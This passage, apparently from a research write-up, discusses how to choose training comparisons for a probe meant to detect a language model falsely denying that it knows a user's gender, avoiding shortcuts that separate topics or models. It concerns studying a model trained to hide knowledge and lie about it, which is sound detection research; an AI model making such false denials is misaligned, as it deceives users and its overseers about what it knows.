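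Such a probe would need carefully chosen comparisons. If it were trained to distinguish the model's false denial that it knows the user's gender from its true denial that it knows the user's age, it could learn to tell the topics apart. If it were trained to distinguish the false denial from the same words from an unmodified model, for which they are true, it could learn to tell the models apart. Training on both comparisons and testing on a different secret would make either shortcut much less useful.
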